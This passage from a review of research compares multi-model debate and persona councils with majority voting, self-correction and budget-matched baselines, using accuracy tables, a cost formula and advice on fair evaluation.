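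On a set of very hard science questions, a different limit put the vote at a disadvantage. A mistake in the settings gave eight reasoning models (models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer) only 4,096 tokens for their reasoning. Separate samples often ran out of tokens partway through, while debaters in later rounds could start from the others' conclusions. With this limit in place, debate led the vote by 3.2 points across the 23 models. With the full 40,960 tokens, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which is no clear difference.

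In that corrected test, debate typically wrote 60% as many tokens as the vote, because the later rounds reached a conclusion sooner. Debate could therefore take less computation on hard questions if writing tokens accounts for most of it. Anyone running such a comparison should check how many replies on each side are empty or cut off before trusting the result.

### Mixed teams against votes by the same models

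Debate among different models might help more than debate among personas of one model. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng assembled 80 teams of three different models. They had each team debate for three rounds and compared the result with a vote over nine separate answers, three from each model.

Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%. The vote led by 1.04 points, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.61, and by 0.93 points on a second set of questions. Debate won 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team and its rival. Giving more weight to the votes of better models increased the vote's lead to 1.35 points.

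A few teams did better. When all three members were strong models, debate led by 0.44 points. Teams of five members drawn from four models were about level with a vote over 15 samples, and some beat it by 2.8 points on the exam questions. That 2.8-point lead was the only clear win for debate among 20 breakdowns by team type and task, so it could easily be due to chance.

Mixing the models was still worthwhile. In 19 cases, teams of weak or middling models beat their own best member by at least ten points. But in those cases, the average gain over the best member was larger with a vote (16.4 points) than with debate (13.5). The mixed groups that improved on their opening estimates of disks in a jar were compared with an easier baseline, a plain average of three answers.

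### How much better the debaters have to become

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives a hurdle that a debate must clear to beat a vote with the same number of tokens. For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the chance that one answer is right, and measure its lead over a coin toss by

z(p) = (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p))

By the usual normal approximation, a majority of M independent answers is right with probability Φ(√M · z(p)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next step is to convert the debate's tokens into samples. If *n* members debate for *t* rounds and each reads the others' latest replies, the debate costs as much as *k* separate answers:

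k = nt + (t − 1) · n(n − 1) · s

Here *s* is the reply's share of the tokens in one separate answer, and the second term is the cost of reading the other members. The rival therefore votes with *k* independent answers. The debate votes with *n* correlated ones, whose effective number is M = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the debaters' final answers. Comparing the two votes gives the condition for the debate to win:

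z(p after debate) > Λ · z(p before debate), with Λ = √(k/M)

In the paper's example, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds and used as many tokens as 22.4 separate answers. The last column applies the formula to a model that starts at 60%.

| Correlation between the debaters | Λ | Accuracy each debater needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 2.99 | 76% |
| 0.50 | 3.67 | 80% |

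Correlation among members makes it harder for a council to beat other uses of the same computation. Members usually become less independent as they read one another, so the difficulty tends to grow with each round of debate.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns against treating these values of Λ as predictions. The formula assumes two possible answers, while the questions in the experiment had ten, and a single sample was right less than half the time. The values only show how the hurdle grows with correlation.

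The formula also treats the extra samples as independent across the whole test, which they are not. It reverses on questions that the model usually gets wrong, because extra samples make the vote worse there. If a single answer is right 40% of the time, the accuracy of each uncorrelated debater could fall to 30% and the council would still match the vote, but both methods would then be right only about one time in six. Debate has its best chance on such questions, but it has to raise the members' accuracy above 50% to be of much use.

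In the experiment, debate scored 56.7% on 250 exam questions, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 29% fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate, so a small advantage for debate remains possible. By the end, the debaters all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples.

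The experiment also included a placebo, in which the debaters read replies about other questions instead of the one they were answering. They scored 55.0%, nearly as high as with the real debate. Most of the improvement over a single answer may therefore have come from making several attempts rather than from the arguments.

### Debate against reconsidering alone

A model can also use the same computation to revise its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with isolated self-correction, their name for the reflection control. Ten copies of a small model, without personas, answered each question and then revised their answers twice before voting. In one condition they read the others' answers and reasoning, in another they read reasoning about unrelated problems, and in a third they saw only their own previous answer.

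| Model and task | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, maths | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, exam questions | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

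Debate scored below self-correction in every row, although the differences for Llama are small enough to be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and almost all of the extra tokens were input. On maths, Qwen generated about 2,400 tokens per problem with either method, but debate used 15,812 input tokens and self-correction used 3,060. Self-correction did at least as well with fewer tokens, so the unequal budgets don't weaken the conclusion.

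Ministral's collapse on maths is less trustworthy than the other results because replies there were limited to 350 tokens. With the same limit on the exam questions, 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers were unusable, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 for those questions but not for maths.

The maths results also show that voting isn't always the best use of extra computation. In the first round, at least one of the ten Qwen copies had the right answer on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. After the copies had each revised alone for two rounds, at least one was right on 70.3%. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines, so revision probably helped by giving the model more room to work. On the exam questions, a single Qwen agent with ten times the usual output allowance scored six points higher than the ten-agent debate while using a fraction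 of the tokens.

### Contending voices inside one model's reasoning

Longer reasoning may already contain something like a debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models built on the same bases. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro label conversational behaviours in the models' reasoning on 8,262 problems. The table shows how much more often each behaviour appeared in the reasoning models, after adjusting for text length.

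| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question and answering it | +35 points | +46 points |
| Switching to another perspective | +21 points | +38 points |
| Reconciling conflicting views | +19 points | +34 points |

On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 checked its own steps partway through, writing "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." The ordinary model never checked its steps on that problem and gave a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1 also did more of this checking on harder problems.

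Two further experiments suggest that the behaviour contributes to accuracy. Kim and colleagues took a smaller DeepSeek model and strengthened an internal feature linked to expressing surprise in conversation, and the model's answers became more accurate. They also trained small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format, and the models started to question themselves and switch perspectives. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than models first trained on monologues, especially early on.

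Whether these count as several voices depends partly on how you describe them, since a model that writes "wait" and corrects a step may just be checking its work. Kim and colleagues also do not compare this inner argument with a council. But if a reasoning model already raises objections to its own ideas, a sceptic persona probably adds less on that model than on an older one. Unlike a single chain of reasoning, a council can start with a blind first round, in which each persona answers without seeing the others' answers.

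### Larger models and open questions

Nearly all of these tests used small models and questions with an answer key. Small models are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and they make enough mistakes to leave room for a method to improve their accuracy. People who consult a council usually have a much stronger model and a question without an agreed answer.

The evidence on larger models is thin and mixed. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, scored higher with the persona trio than with nine samples on both the exam questions (87% against 83%) and the common-sense questions (91% against 89%), but both gaps could be chance. In the *PACE* audit, multi-agent systems on proprietary frontier models averaged 3.4 points below their sampled or budget-matched baselines. That average covers many designs, few of them persona councils. The audit's one study with a positive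 result, by Florian Wunderlich and colleagues, used Llama 3.1 70B. Debate scored 70.0%, against 68.7% for a vote over ten samples with roughly comparable computation. There are no budget-matched tests of persona councils on current frontier models.

The only free-text task in these experiments shows how hard a fair comparison is. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng had their models write biographies of 40 computer scientists, and other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the judges could verify, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% for debate, 51.8% for debate with personas and 64.6% for nine separate biographies. But the 64.6% pools the claims from all nine texts, and a reader wants one biography. The comparison between the two kinds of debate is fairer because each pools three texts. Even there, personas clearly lowered accuracy only according to the judge from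 Google, not the two from OpenAI.

The score also rewarded caution. A model with only 1.2 billion weights scored highest in the debates, partly because it declined to write about unfamiliar people. A measure for open questions therefore has to count omissions as well as errors.

Majority voting doesn't work on essays, so councils that write them need a different baseline. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing a council with separate drafts plus one final call that reads them all and writes or selects the answer, using the same total number of tokens. For the expense-fraud council, 24,500 tokens would be enough for 30 drafts and the final call. The final call may be a weak point, since a design in which models combined one another's answers scored 7.2 points below a vote in the exam-question experiment. A council could also be compared with a single long chain of reasoning that uses the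 same number of tokens.

People or models from several companies could then compare the final texts without knowing which method produced them. Planting faults, as in the test with damaged grant proposals, makes the comparison firmer because the judges can count how many each method finds. The designer should also finalize the personas using one set of cases and run the comparison on another. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi in which no design was truly better than the rival, picking the best of 20 designs and judging it on the same cases produced a false success 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% on fresh cases.

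A council also produces a record of objections and replies, which a comparison of final texts does not assess. To measure the record's value, a researcher could give people a mix of sound and flawed recommendations, half of them with the record and half without, and ask which ones they would follow. If the record helps readers reject more flawed recommendations without rejecting more sound ones, a council could be worth its extra tokens even when its recommendations are no better than the editor's. The editor should also have to supply a list of objections and replies, since a single call can write one.
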